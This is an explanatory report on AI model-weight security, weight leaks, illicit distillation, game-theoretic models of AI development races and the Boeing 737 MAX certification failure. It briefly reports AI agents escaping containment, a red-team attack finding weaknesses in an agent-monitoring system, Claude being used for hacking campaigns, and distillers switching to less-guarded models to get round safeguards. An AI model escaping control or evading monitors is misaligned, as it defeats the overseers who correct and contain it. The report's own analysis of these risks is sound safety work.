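Governments regularly have to choose between telling a manufacturer about a flaw, which makes the product's users safer, and keeping the flaw secret so they can use it to spy. The US government weighs these options through its Vulnerabilities Equities Process, which The Washington Times (2017) traces to the Obama administration. The White House first published the process's charter in November 2017. Inside Privacy's *White House Releases Vulnerability Equities Policy and Processes* attributes the publication partly to criticism over attacks that had allegedly used flaws the government withheld.

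Under the charter, an agency that learns of a flaw unknown to the public submits it to a review board, whose members include the NSA, the CIA, the FBI and the departments of Commerce and Homeland Security. The board considers how widely people use the product, how likely others are to find the flaw and how much harm it could do, and compares these risks with the flaw's value for intelligence or law enforcement. It tries to reach consensus and votes if it can't. If it votes for disclosure, the government tells the manufacturer within seven business days "when possible", according to EPIC's *White House Vulnerability Review Charter Provides Process for Disclosing Tech Flaws* (2017). If the board decides to keep the flaw secret, it must reconsider every year.

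The NSA has a conflict of interest because it runs the board's secretariat and has strong reasons to keep flaws secret. The process also has no basis in statute. Andi Wilson, a policy analyst at the think tank New America, complained in FCW's *White House goes public with bug disclosure policy* (2017) that any administration could change it "with the stroke of a pen." Whether a flaw should be kept secret also depends on how well the agency can guard it. Even a careful board would have underestimated the danger of EternalBlue if it had assumed that the NSA would not lose it.

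### What carries over to model weights

A stolen model, like a stolen hacking tool, is a complete copy that is easy to duplicate and that its developer cannot recall. The developer still has the original, so it may not notice the theft. The thief also escapes the developer's monitoring, account bans and classifiers.

Stolen model weights can be harder to counter than EternalBlue, which depended on a single flaw that Microsoft could fix. A model that is good at hacking can look for new flaws after one is fixed. Defenders can at best find and fix the likely targets first. Anthropic tried this with Claude Mythos, whose hacking ability it considered too dangerous for general release. Through Project Glasswing, it gave selected organisations access to the model so that they could secure critical software.

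Weights are easier to contain in another respect, because the largest models need many expensive chips, while EternalBlue ran on ordinary computers. NTIA, the US telecommunications agency, noted in a 2024 report on widely available weights that large or heavily used models are more likely to run in commercial data centres, where legal requests to take them down have more effect. This would hinder a criminal gang that stole a frontier model, but a government with its own data centres could ignore such requests.

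### The LLaMA leak

In February 2023 Meta announced LLaMA, a family of language models in four sizes, and let researchers apply for the weights. About a week later, somebody posted a download link on 4chan, an anonymous message board. Meta asked websites to remove copies, but the files kept circulating, and within days programmers had the smallest version running on a laptop.

Meta did not know LLaMA to be dangerous, and it turned out not to be. The models could write passable text and code, but they were weaker than the best commercial models of the time, and no disaster followed. Two US senators wrote to Meta in June to criticise its safeguards. In July Meta deliberately published the weights of the next version, Llama 2. The leak was therefore an involuntary deployment without a known danger. It shows that a developer keeps little control over a model once it has given copies to a large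 group, however carefully it vets each member.

A model made by the French company Mistral leaked online in a similar way in January 2024. Mistral's chief executive blamed an employee of a customer that had early access. In both cases the developer had legitimately shared the weights with outsiders before anyone leaked them. Companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic can avoid this risk with their best models by keeping the weights on servers they control, so anyone who wants a copy has to steal it.

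### RAND's attackers and security levels

Nevo, Karpur and colleagues wrote *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report for the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, on how hard weights should be to steal. They identified 38 ways to steal weights and estimated which attackers could manage each. They sorted attackers into five classes by skill, people, time and money, and defined five security levels to match.

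| Security level | Attackers it is meant to withstand | Rough resources of those attackers |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs | One capable person, several days, up to $1,000 |
| 2 | Professionals looking for easy targets | One capable person, several weeks, up to $10,000 |
| 3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | Ten experienced professionals, several months, up to $1 million |
| 4 | Routine operations by leading state hacking agencies | 100 people, a year, up to $10 million, with state support |
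| 5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | 1,000 people, several years, up to $1 billion, with infrastructure built over decades |

The levels are cumulative, but even level 5 doesn't guarantee protection. *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, a 2026 attempt to turn level 5 into detailed requirements for data centres, says it "could plausibly thwart" the most capable institutions in the world. Nevo and colleagues recommended that developers move their weights onto a few closely monitored systems, let fewer people access the weights and hire outsiders to test the defences. They thought stopping the most capable states would take far more investment over several years.

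RAND's scale measures attackers by headcount and budget, and AI is making both less informative about what an attacker can do. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes hacking operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. Lone criminals and a political activist used Claude to run campaigns against many victims that Anthropic thinks would have needed many skilled people a year earlier. If that is right, some attackers who belonged in RAND's second class in 2024 can now do what the third class could do then, and a company that hasn't changed its security has become easier to steal from.

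Knowledge of how a company trains its models is also worth stealing, because a rival who has it may be able to build something similar. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* extends the five levels to this knowledge. It is harder to guard than weights because it is spread across code, documents and people's heads, and an employee can give some of it away in a brief conversation.

### Where the leading companies stand

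On 4 December 2026 the Financial Times, citing security reviews and two people familiar with the matter, reported that OpenAI and Anthropic were both at or just below level 3. A company at that level should be able to keep out most criminals but not skilled government hackers. Faisal (2026) summarises the report in *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn* and adds that Reuters could not verify it. Brianna Rosen, who has examined security at both companies and used to work for the National Security Council, said they were "not even fully" at level 3. Anthropic objected that RAND had carried out the assessments without access to its internal systems.

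That objection to a precise score is fair, but Anthropic's own documents support the general conclusion. In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic said it designed its protections to stop most attackers who do not work for a state. It excluded states that specifically target the company and about ten other groups with comparable resources. It also excluded "sophisticated insiders", which it defined as people who have continuing access to systems that process weights or can request temporary access. These employees have the best opportunity to steal the weights. RAND's level 3 is supposed to cover insiders, so even Anthropic's stated aim falls somewhat short of it.

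The company repeated the exclusions in August. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blogger's commentary, notes Anthropic's statement that no frontier developer can currently withstand such attackers. Anthropic expects the problem to grow because it is adding data centres and its models are improving faster than its defences. Blocking other ways of accessing a model's abilities also makes stealing the weights more attractive. The report lists ten controls, such as limits on how fast data can leave sensitive systems and a requirement that a second employee approve access to weights. Anthropic redacted caveats about six of them.

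Intruders have already reached other valuable assets at these companies. International Business Times' *Hackers Used Anthropic's Claude to Break Into OpenAI* (2026) reports that in September 2026 three researchers at Hacktron, a small security firm in India, used Claude to break into OpenAI and reached private code. They were taking part in a bug-hunting programme, according to Rao (2026), in *AI cybersecurity risks explode as Claude used to break into ChatGPT*, so OpenAI lost nothing to an enemy. But a team of three is far smaller than the team of ten professionals that level 3 should stop. The comparison is imperfect, because a company may guard its weights much better than its code.

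The New York Times reported in 2024 that a hacker had entered OpenAI's internal messaging system in 2023 and taken details of the company's technology from employees' discussions. The hacker did not reach the systems where OpenAI builds its models.

In April 2026, Anthropic lost control of who could use Claude Mythos Preview. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic investigates unauthorized access to restricted Claude Mythos AI model* (2026) reported that members of a private online forum had been using the model since the day Anthropic announced its limited release, though not for hacking. Anthropic's August report appears to describe the same incident. Contractors at companies that label data for Anthropic had obtained a key to its models and could use Mythos Preview for about two weeks. Anthropic cut them off within 90 minutes of finding out, and it says they never reached the weights.

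Insiders have stolen AI technology too. In 2024, US prosecutors charged Linwei Ding, a software engineer at Google, with copying confidential files while secretly working with Chinese technology companies. A jury convicted him of economic espionage and theft of trade secrets in January 2026. The files described Google's chips and the software that links them into supercomputers for training AI, but contained no model weights.

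There is no public evidence that anyone has stolen the weights of a leading closed model from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google. This is only mildly reassuring, because a competent spy agency would keep such a theft quiet, and the victim might not notice or announce it. The public learned that the NSA had lost its tools only because the thieves published them. Still, a criminal who had a frontier model would probably want to sell or use it, and nobody has reported finding a copy for sale.

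AI companies may also hold secrets of the kind the NSA lost. Faisal reports that on 2 December the NSA warned of a "significant threat" to cryptographic systems from undisclosed discoveries by leading AI companies. An adversary who stole those discoveries could in theory read large amounts of sensitive data. The charter for deciding whether to disclose such flaws binds federal agencies, but a company that finds one on its own has no similar duty to submit the decision to a board.

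### Copying a model through its answers

A rival can copy some of a model's abilities without obtaining its weights. In distillation, a developer collects many answers from a strong "teacher" model and trains a weaker "student" to imitate them. Companies do this legitimately with their own models to make cheaper versions. In March 2023, Stanford researchers spent less than $600 turning the smallest LLaMA model into a passable assistant by training it on 52,000 examples written by an OpenAI model. Anthropic calls distillation illicit when someone does it covertly, at large scale and without permission, usually through fake accounts.

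Anthropic says seven Chinese companies have done this to Claude since its first disclosure in February 2026. It gave numbers for five of them, but the numbers cover periods too different for a direct comparison.

| Company | Period in 2026 | Exchanges with Claude |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | May to July | over 151 million |
| Moonshot | May to July | over 23 million |
| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | over 12.1 million |
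| Zhipu | 17 days in June and July | over 3.4 million |
| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | over 400,000 |

These are one company's accusations against its competitors, and outsiders cannot check how it identified them. The number of exchanges is also a poor guide to how much the student models improved. In its August report, Anthropic treats about 10,000 transcripts as enough for a successful attack if they measurably improve a model at coding, hacking or biology. All five totals are far above that, but Anthropic has not published measurements of how much any of the Chinese models improved as a result.

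Distillation is a weaker form of theft than copying weights, because the thief still has to train a different model, the student, which is usually worse than its teacher. But Anthropic found in its own experiments that a student can gain dangerous abilities in biology or hacking even if the collected answers contain little about either. The safeguards around the teacher also don't carry over to the student.

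Anthropic says it has seen no attempts to distil Mythos 5 or Mythos Preview, which are closed to the general public. Restricting access therefore seems to work, though it also keeps out honest users. Better safeguards help too, but they can divert distillers to less protected models, including those of competitors. Zhipu, which makes the GLM models that Hugging Face used to analyse the July break-in, first tried to distil hacking skill from Anthropic's Fable model and gave up because of its safeguards. It then moved to an older Claude model and another American company's best model, because its staff thought they were less well protected.

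### What tighter security costs

Better security would slow the companies down. In *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers*, Mehta (2026) reports Rosen as saying that they would need to cut systems off from outside networks, check their suppliers more strictly and give fewer employees access to sensitive information. Researchers would then have to wait for permission to try an idea, or work without tools that need the internet.

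Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap* records that in May 2026 the company postponed a project on extreme security by four and a half months to work on more ordinary improvements. It doubted that isolated networks would be practical within one or two years. By October it had built prototypes of isolated environments and was running real work in them to measure the loss of productivity. It had done less on physical security. It now plans to isolate some of the systems that run its models "in the near future". Anthropic thinks its AI could automate the work of large research teams as soon as early 2027, so protection against states may come after the models that most need it.

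Security can also reduce outside scrutiny. Anthropic has a good reason to redact the caveats about its controls, since they would help a thief, but the redactions also prevent the public from judging whether the controls work. Limiting access could shut out independent researchers, who sometimes find what a company has missed. A METR employee spent three weeks attacking Anthropic's system for monitoring its own agents and found several new weaknesses, some of which the company has since fixed. A company can give a few trusted outsiders access under strict conditions, as Anthropic did here, but the company then chooses who inspects it.

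Some of these precautions are worth taking even for a company that cares only about its profits, because its weights are among its most valuable property. But if the weights were stolen or leaked, other people would suffer part of the damage, as hospitals and shipping companies did after the NSA lost EternalBlue. A company that isolates its systems also slows its own work, and may fall behind a rival that hasn't done so. Anne Neuberger, a former US deputy national security adviser, told the Financial Times that the companies could do a lot more and "should frankly be required to." A legal requirement would slow every American developer, though not their competitors abroad.

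## Why a competitor deploys what it believes is dangerous

A company that fears falling behind may put off security work. It may even release a system that it believes could cause a disaster, because it expects a rival to release something just as dangerous. Economists and philosophers have built mathematical models of this situation. In many of them, nobody is malicious or mistaken about the danger, yet everyone ends up worse off than if they had all been careful.

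### Racing to the precipice

*Racing to the precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models *n* teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability *c* between 0 and μ, and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

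A team gets a payoff of 1 if its own AI works, 1 − *e* if a rival's AI works, and 0 if there is a disaster, whoever caused it. The number *e* measures enmity. At *e* = 0 a team doesn't care who wins, and at *e* = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

In the simplest case, no team knows anybody's capability, including its own. Suppose all the teams have chosen the same safety level, and one of them lowers its own by a tiny amount ε. Its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning is worth *se* more to it than losing to a rival, so it gains ε*se*/μ. But it already had a 1/*n* chance of winning, and in those cases its AI is now more dangerous, which costs it ε/*n*. The teams stop cutting when the gain equals the loss, which happens at

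*s* = μ / (*en*)

The chance of disaster is then 1 − μ/(*en*). If μ is at least *en*, every team chooses complete safety.

With two teams, *e* = 1 and μ = 1, each team chooses a safety level of 0.5, which gives a 50% chance of disaster and an expected payoff of 0.25 per team. If both chose complete safety, each would win half the time with no risk of disaster, for an expected payoff of 0.5. But either team could then do better by lowering its own safety level. The outcome with a 50% risk is a Nash equilibrium, meaning that neither team can improve its payoff by changing only its own choice.

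More teams raise the risk because each team is less likely to win. It therefore loses less by making its own AI more dangerous, while cutting safety still raises its chance of winning by as much as before. More enmity between teams raises the risk because a team will accept more danger to avoid losing.

Knowledge of capabilities also raises the risk, because a team that knows it is weak will cut safety to have a better chance of winning, whereas a team that knows nothing about its position chooses a safety level to suit the average case. If all the teams know each other's capabilities, the strongest team's precautions depend on its lead over the second team, Δ. The second team can catch up only by accepting a safety level Δ below the leader's. Doing so is worthwhile until the leader's safety level falls to Δ/*e*, so a leader with a tiny lead takes almost no precautions.

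With μ = 2, the formulas give these chances of disaster:

| What each team knows | 2 teams, *e* = 0.5 | 2 teams, *e* = 1 | 5 teams, *e* = 0.5 | 5 teams, *e* = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 0% | 20% | 60% |
| Only its own capability | 19% | 33% | 44% | 67% |
| Everyone's capability | 23% | 42% | 45% | 67% |

There are exceptions. If μ and enmity are both low, it can be safer for teams to know everyone's capability than only their own. If μ is high and teams know only their own capability, adding teams can lower the risk, because only weak teams take risks and a weak team is less likely to win against many others.

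The model omits the option of not deploying, which matters most for voluntary deployment. In it, somebody always builds the AI, so a team can't prevent a disaster by declining to compete. Teams also choose their safety level only once and cannot respond to each other.

### "If we don't, they will"

Suppose a developer thinks its own system has a 10% chance of causing a disaster, its rival's system has a 12% chance, and the rival is 90% likely to deploy.

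| What happens | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|
| The developer waits, and the rival deploys with probability 90% | 0.9 × 12% = 10.8% |
| The developer deploys, and the rival stops | 10% |
| The developer deploys, the rival still deploys with probability 90%, and the risks are independent | 1 − (0.9 × 0.892) ≈ 19.7% |
| Both hold back | 0% |

The developer can argue that deploying is safer, because 10% is less than 10.8%, but this assumes that deploying stops the rival. If the rival might still deploy, its risk adds to the developer's 10%. The total stays below 10.8% only if the developer's release cuts the rival's chance of deploying from 90% to less than about 7%. This might happen if the first system were powerful enough to end the race, but in an ordinary market, companies usually answer a competitor's release with one of their own.

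The third row depends on the risks being independent, but the argument also fails if they are closely linked. If both systems have the same flaws, the rival's would cause a disaster whenever the developer's would. In that case, if the rival's behaviour is unchanged, deploying gives a risk of 11.8%, which is still higher than the risk from waiting.

The developer should also question the 90% chance that its rival will deploy. If the chance is below 83%, waiting is safer even if a release would certainly stop the rival. And the rival's decision may depend on what the developer does. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) argues that racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people, makes opponents more likely to race too. A developer that cites its rival as a reason to deploy may be giving the rival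 the same reason. It might still deploy for the profits, but then it can't claim to be reducing the danger.

A worse catastrophe doesn't necessarily make a developer more cautious. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) points out that a catastrophe caused by AGI would hurt a developer even if its rival caused it. The harm therefore counts against waiting as well as deploying and cancels out of the decision, whereas an investor normally has more reason to wait when a mistake would cost more. In the example above, a developer that is sure its release will stop the rival has more reason to deploy if the disaster would be worse, because the 0.8-point reduction in risk is then worth more to it. The paper calls the conditions under which firms deploy despite the shared risk a "suicide region". Making each firm liable for the harm it causes or sharing the prize can remove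 this region.

### The unilateralist's curse

Developers can release something dangerous even if they aren't competing. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) considers a group whose members all want what is best for everyone, and where any member can take an action that affects the rest. If each member relies on their own judgment, the action will be taken more often than it should be, because only one member has to overestimate the benefits.

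Suppose ten developers have similar models, releasing any of them would be a mistake, and each developer has an independent 5% chance of wrongly judging release worthwhile. The chance that at least one releases its model is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. With twenty developers, it is about 64%.

*Response to the Unilateralist's Curse* (Armstrong, 2016) starts from a similar problem in auctions, where the winner may have paid too much, since everyone else thought the item was worth less. If nine other developers hold back, a developer inclined to deploy should treat their restraint as evidence that it has misjudged the danger. The EA Forum's article on the curse includes the introduction of rabbits to Australia among its examples. It suggests deliberating with others before acting, deciding as a group, or deferring to the other members.

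The 40% figure is probably too high for ten developers who read the same research and run similar tests, because they will tend to make the same mistakes. If their judgments were identical, the chance would be 5%. But developers also differ in how much they care about the danger. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that the least cautious developer may determine the outcome. It cites a 2020 survey that found 72 AGI projects in 37 countries, including several projects run by people who dismissed safety concerns. Most of the 72 had little chance of building a frontier model, so the number of developers that matter is much smaller.

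*The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*, a blog post, objects to how people use the idea, especially to stop someone from doing something that might cause harm. If each of ten developers has a 5% chance of wrongly objecting to a beneficial release, requiring everyone's consent will block it about 40% of the time. Caution makes more sense when a release can't be undone, as with published weights, because a developer that wrongly waits can still release later.

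### Rivals that can watch each other and stop

Armstrong and colleagues found that teams usually take more risks if they know more about each other. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) reaches a different conclusion because its firms can respond to each other. In the model, two firms advance a technology until they choose to stop, and stopping is permanent. Only further advances risk a disaster, which would end both firms' profits. If each firm can see immediately when the other stops, neither goes beyond a certain threshold. At that threshold, a firm whose rival has stopped would rather stop too, so either can stop and expect the other to follow.

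This can fail if news of a stop travels slowly, because the firm that stops first loses ground while its rival carries on and the danger continues. If the delay is long enough, there is an equilibrium in which both firms race forever and a disaster is certain. Distrust can be worse, because if each firm has too little confidence that its rival is the kind that would ever stop, neither stops in any equilibrium. Faster news doesn't always help, since at middling levels of trust it gives each firm a reason to keep going until it sees the other stop.

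AI executives have described their position in similar terms. Fudenberg and Koh quote Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, who was asked in January 2026 whether he would advocate a pause if he knew every competitor would pause too. He replied, "I think so." Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, said he would prefer that as well, but that an enforceable agreement was "very hard" to get.

In *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), Fudenberg and Koh let firms pause and resume. Safety research advances at a fixed speed *g*, which is slower than the firms' top speed of 1, and there is a risk of disaster whenever the leading firm gets ahead of it. A firm's profit grows at rate α with its own capability and shrinks at rate β with its rival's. What happens depends on λ, a measure of how dangerous racing is:

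- If λ is below (1 − *g*)(α − β), the firms race, and they cannot sustain a safe pace.
- If λ is between that value and (1 − *g*)α, racing is an equilibrium and so is pacing, in which they slow down to let safety research keep up.
- If λ is above (1 − *g*)α, pacing is an equilibrium and all-out racing no longer is.

With α = 2, β = 1 and *g* = 0.5, the boundaries are 0.5 and 1. Fudenberg and Koh work through an example at λ = 0.9, which lies between them. A firm with a small lead expects its rival to race whatever happens. The leader would earn 0.3396 per unit of its initial profit by slowing down until the rival catches up, and 0.3448 by racing immediately, so it races. If it expected the rival to slow down after catching up, it would slow down too.

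A firm that can hide a new model for long enough before deploying it can exceed the pace it shares with its rival and build a lasting lead before the rival notices. Letting outsiders report on unreleased models would help the rival notice sooner.

### More firms and one firm's restraint

Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, study firms that divide limited resources between speed and safety. Like Armstrong and colleagues, they find that more firms make the race more dangerous. They also find that once the number of firms passes a critical level, firms race even though achieving AGI has a negative expected value for them. Dziuda told UChicago Harris (2026) that a catastrophe would also affect firms that stayed out of the race, so "they may as well participate and hope to be the one that wins."

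The effect of giving each firm more resources also changes at this number of firms. More resources always bring AGI sooner, but with few firms they can reduce the risk, because each firm can do more safety work as well as move faster. A limit on computing power could therefore increase the risk in a market with two or three firms.

Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that a firm can slow its rivals by credibly committing to go slowly itself. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, is less optimistic about how much this achieves. In his main example, three racing laboratories spend half their computing power on making AI more capable. They get through the most dangerous stretch of development in 18 months, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. A common rule that maximised their joint payoff would lengthen this stretch to 69 months and reduce the risk to 6%. If only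 one laboratory adopted the slower pace, the other two would cut the share of computing power they spend on capabilities from 50% to 35%. The risk would then fall to 57%, achieving 27% of the reduction the common rule would bring.

Gan explains the speed by asking how much one more month of delay would have to reduce the industry's cumulative hazard, a running total of the monthly danger, before a laboratory accepted it. The minimum reduction is 0.25 percentage points under the common rule and 8.3 points for a racing laboratory. The racing laboratory counts only a third of the danger it adds, but it hurries mainly because of the contest for the commercial prize, which accounts for 7.5 of the 8.3 points.

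These numbers are not evidence that real laboratories are racing. Gan took the 75% and the 18 months from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. He assumed a 50% research share and set the strength of the contest so that the laboratories would choose it. With a starting risk of 25%, the common rule reduces the risk to 3.8%, but the contest explains much less of the difference.

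### How people behave in a simulated race

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) tested this kind of competition by having pairs of people repeatedly choose between safe and unsafe development. *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026), which reuses the game, gives the rules. A safe choice moved a company forward by 1 and cost money, while an unsafe one moved it forward by 1.5. After a hidden number of rounds, the leader won the prize but faced a chance of a setback. The chance rose with the number of unsafe choices it had made, to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90% depending on the version of the game.

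Players made more unsafe choices when they were behind or when their opponent had chosen unsafely. This supports the idea that people take risks because they fear losing, even when they would bear the consequences themselves. It is weaker evidence about AI companies, whose managers have far more at stake and more time to think. The risk in the game also fell only on the winner, and in an earlier model from *To regulate or not* (2019) it falls only on the unsafe player, whereas a real disaster would harm everyone else too.

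### Why competition need not end in disaster

In racing models, safety usually slows a developer down, but some safety work makes a product better. In *AI arms race*, an online discussion of Armstrong and colleagues' paper, a reader suggested that teams would have to be safe in at least some respects for their systems to be effective in the real world. Poor safety can also waste time, as when OpenAI had to pause training in September 2026 after its agents escaped again. Companies have good commercial reasons to do safety work that improves their products or prevents delays, so the models apply better to precautions that take time and mainly protect other people.

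*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) notes that liability and the demand for reliable products, which may have kept drug companies careful, can also restrain AI companies. These pressures work best when failures are frequent, visible and traceable to the company responsible. They work less well when the victims are outsiders, like the hospitals that WannaCry hit. If a disaster killed everyone, no one would be left to sue or switch suppliers.

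Companies or governments could also agree to slow down. People who doubt this often compare the race to a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each side does best by racing, whatever the other does, so neither can trust the other's promise to stop. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum reject this comparison, as does *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, an essay by a philosophy teacher. If Hassabis and Amodei meant what they said, each would rather stop if the others did. They would then need assurance that the others had stopped, which is easier to provide than a penalty large enough to outweigh the rewards of racing.

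The laboratories in Gan's model need a binding rule, because each would gain by speeding up while the others kept to the slower pace. But each laboratory chooses one speed and sticks to it, so none can punish a rival for cheating. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, a firm can respond to cheating by racing again, and that threat is sometimes enough to deter both firms. Real companies are closer to these firms, since they can change course within weeks. But they are much worse at seeing what their rivals are doing, because a company can keep racing on models it hasn't released.

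The agreements so far are weak. In September 2026 Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chip company Nvidia signed a voluntary accord at the White House on safety controls and audits. Gan notes that the accord has no penalties and sets no limit on speed. Its safety audits could still reduce the risk, but in his model the laboratories would offset part of that reduction by racing faster. American companies that want to make a stronger agreement among themselves also have to consider antitrust law, which restricts agreements between competitors.

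## Boeing's 737 MAX: a known risk kept in service

Carlsmith's remark that people would not fly in planes that kept crashing applies to faults that appear quickly, but the Boeing 737 MAX had a fault that appeared rarely. The aircraft carried passengers for 17 months before the first crash and stayed in service for more than four months afterwards, until a second crash brought the death toll to 346. The case is a useful comparison for AI because documents record commercial pressure, an automated system and written warnings about that system, all within one company.

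The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's report, *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), made many of those documents public. The committee's Democratic staff wrote the report, which often reads like a prosecutor's case but relies heavily on internal records from Boeing and the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US regulator.

### Pressure from the A320neo

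In December 2010 Boeing's European rival Airbus launched the A320neo, with new engines meant to improve fuel efficiency by up to 15%. Boeing was leaning towards building an entirely new aircraft late in the decade. In January 2011 the head of its commercial airplane division told staff that it was hard to find a business case for putting new engines on the old 737. That spring American Airlines, which had bought only Boeing aircraft for more than a decade, warned that it was about to order hundreds from Airbus. By August Boeing had announced a 737 with new engines and had commitments for 496 planes. One analyst estimated that adapting the 737 would cost about $3 billion, compared with $10 billion for a new design.

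Airlines could also save money if their pilots needed little retraining, so Boeing set a design objective that 737 pilots could switch to the MAX without simulator training. It promised Southwest Airlines a discount of at least $1 million per aircraft if the FAA required such training. Southwest had 200 on firm order by 2017 and options on 191 more, so the promise could have cost Boeing nearly $400 million. Managers rejected an engineer's proposal for an extra airspeed indicator because of its cost and because it might have led to simulator training.

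### MCAS and the ten-second test

The new engines were larger, so Boeing mounted them further forward and higher on the wings. In some conditions, this tended to make the plane's nose rise. If a wing meets the air at too steep an angle, it stalls and loses lift, so Boeing added software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which pushed the nose down when the angle became too steep.

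The plane had two sensors to measure this angle, but MCAS relied on one at a time. If that sensor wrongly reported a steep angle, MCAS moved the stabiliser, the small wing at the tail, and forced the nose down for up to 10 seconds. The pilots could reverse the movement with a switch, but MCAS could start again five seconds after they released it. To stop it for good, they had to cut the power to the stabiliser with two other switches.

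In November 2012 a Boeing engineer reported that a test pilot in a simulator had taken more than 10 seconds to respond to a mistaken activation of the MCAS flight-control software. FAA guidance assumes that pilots will respond within four seconds. The pilot called the result "catastrophic". One slow reaction doesn't show how often airline crews would fail, but it was a good reason to test more of them. Boeing recorded the result in at least six internal documents between 2015 and 2018, but continued to assume that crews would cope.

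In 2015 a Boeing employee asked whether the failure of a single sensor could set off MCAS. In March 2016 managers approved a more powerful version that also worked at low speed, and Boeing did not repeat its failure analysis. Within hours of the approval, Boeing asked the FAA to let it remove MCAS from the pilots' manual. The FAA officials who agreed did not know about the redesign. That June an engineer asked whether repeated MCAS activation was a safety issue. A colleague thought it was not, except that a pilot who fought the system might gradually end up with the stabiliser far out of position, which is roughly what happened in both crashes.

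Boeing also knew that more than 80% of the fleet lacked a working alert to warn pilots when the two sensors disagreed. It discovered this in August 2017, planned to fix it in 2020, and told neither the airlines nor the FAA until after the first crash. The FAA did not consider the alert necessary for safety, but a working one might have helped crews and mechanics identify a bad sensor.

Knowledge inside Boeing was scattered, as it was at OpenAI before the Hugging Face break-in. The chief project engineer, who approved the 2016 redesign, told the House committee he had not known that MCAS used one sensor, that it could activate repeatedly, or that a test pilot had reacted too slowly. Before October 2018, Boeing's engineers knew that a malfunction could destroy an aircraft but believed that pilots would prevent this. It is therefore debatable whether the MAX was a known danger at its launch,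 but much harder to deny that it was one after the first crash.

### How delegated certification weakened the outside check

The FAA lets manufacturers do much of the work of certifying their own aircraft. It authorises some Boeing employees to check designs on its behalf. These employees know the aircraft well, but Boeing pays and promotes them. In a 2016 Boeing survey of these employees, 39% of those who answered said they had felt undue pressure, and 29% worried about the consequences of reporting it.

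In 2013 Boeing employees agreed to describe MCAS to outsiders as an addition to an existing system. They warned in their notes that calling it a new function might bring "a greater certification and training impact." One of the representatives working for the FAA approved. At least four representatives knew about the ten-second test, and the committee found no evidence that any of them told the FAA.

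Boeing was in effect deciding which facts were important enough to tell the FAA, and it had a financial reason to treat MCAS as minor. According to HSToday, a homeland security news site, the transport department's Inspector General found in 2021 that Boeing and the FAA had followed the established certification process, but that it had still led to a significant misunderstanding of MCAS. Boeing had no legal duty to share the test result. The FAA did not do its own detailed analysis of MCAS until January 2019, and its draft review found no breach of the rules.

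The FAA might not have done better without delegation, because senior officials would still have had to act on the problems that independent inspectors found. The committee describes cases in which FAA managers sided with Boeing against the agency's own specialists, including one about lightning protection on the 787.

### The first crash and the FAA's estimate

On 29 October 2018, Lion Air flight 610 crashed into the sea off Indonesia, killing all 189 people on board. A faulty sensor had led MCAS to push the nose down more than 20 times. MCAS had also pushed the nose down on the plane's previous flight, but an off-duty pilot in the cockpit recognised the problem and told the crew which switches to use.

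Boeing and the FAA reminded pilots of the procedure the following week, in notices that did not name MCAS. The FAA's emergency directive came on 7 November and its risk analysis on 3 December, according to FlightGlobal. The analysis projected about 15 more fatal crashes and more than 2,900 deaths over the life of the fleet if MCAS was not changed, assuming the fleet would eventually reach 4,800 aircraft. The committee gives the fleet's life as 30 years, while the Marco Eagle's *FAA had predicted Boeing 737 Max would have 15 more fatal crashes* (2019) gives it as 45 and the exact projection as 15.4 accidents.

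Keeping the aircraft in service might have seemed tolerable because the estimate of 15.4 crashes covered decades without a fix, and the FAA expected a fix by July 2019. In a rough calculation, 15.4 crashes spread evenly over 4,800 aircraft flying for 30 years work out to one per 9,400 aircraft-years. About 400 aircraft flying for eight months would accumulate about 270 aircraft-years, which gives a 3% chance of another crash before the fix, or 2% if aircraft fly for 45 years. Either figure is high for a modern airliner, but an official who expected the repair to work could see the risk as temporary.

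The estimate depended on how pilots would react. AIN's *FAA Projected MCAS Could Cause 15 More Max Crashes* (2019) reports that the FAA expected 99 of 100 crews to follow the directive and respond successfully within 10 seconds. If one crew in ten failed, the 3% would become about 25%. If half failed, it would be about 75%. Of the two Lion Air crews that had faced the malfunction, one crashed and the other needed help from an extra pilot. Neither had received the new warning, so later crews could reasonably be expected to do better, but nobody had good evidence that only 1% would fail.

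The FAA had estimated the risk but did not treat its estimate as a reason to stop flights. Its head of aviation safety, Ali Bahrami, told committee staff a year later that he was not familiar with the details of the analysis. In February 2019, he and his colleagues had described the Lion Air crash to members of Congress as a "one-off". Aerospace America reported that the FAA's administrator later defended the decision by saying the agency had believed its directive was sufficient. Boeing had told pilots in November 2018 that it might finish a fix in about six weeks. It delivered nearly 150 more aircraft between the crashes, which exposed more people to the fault.

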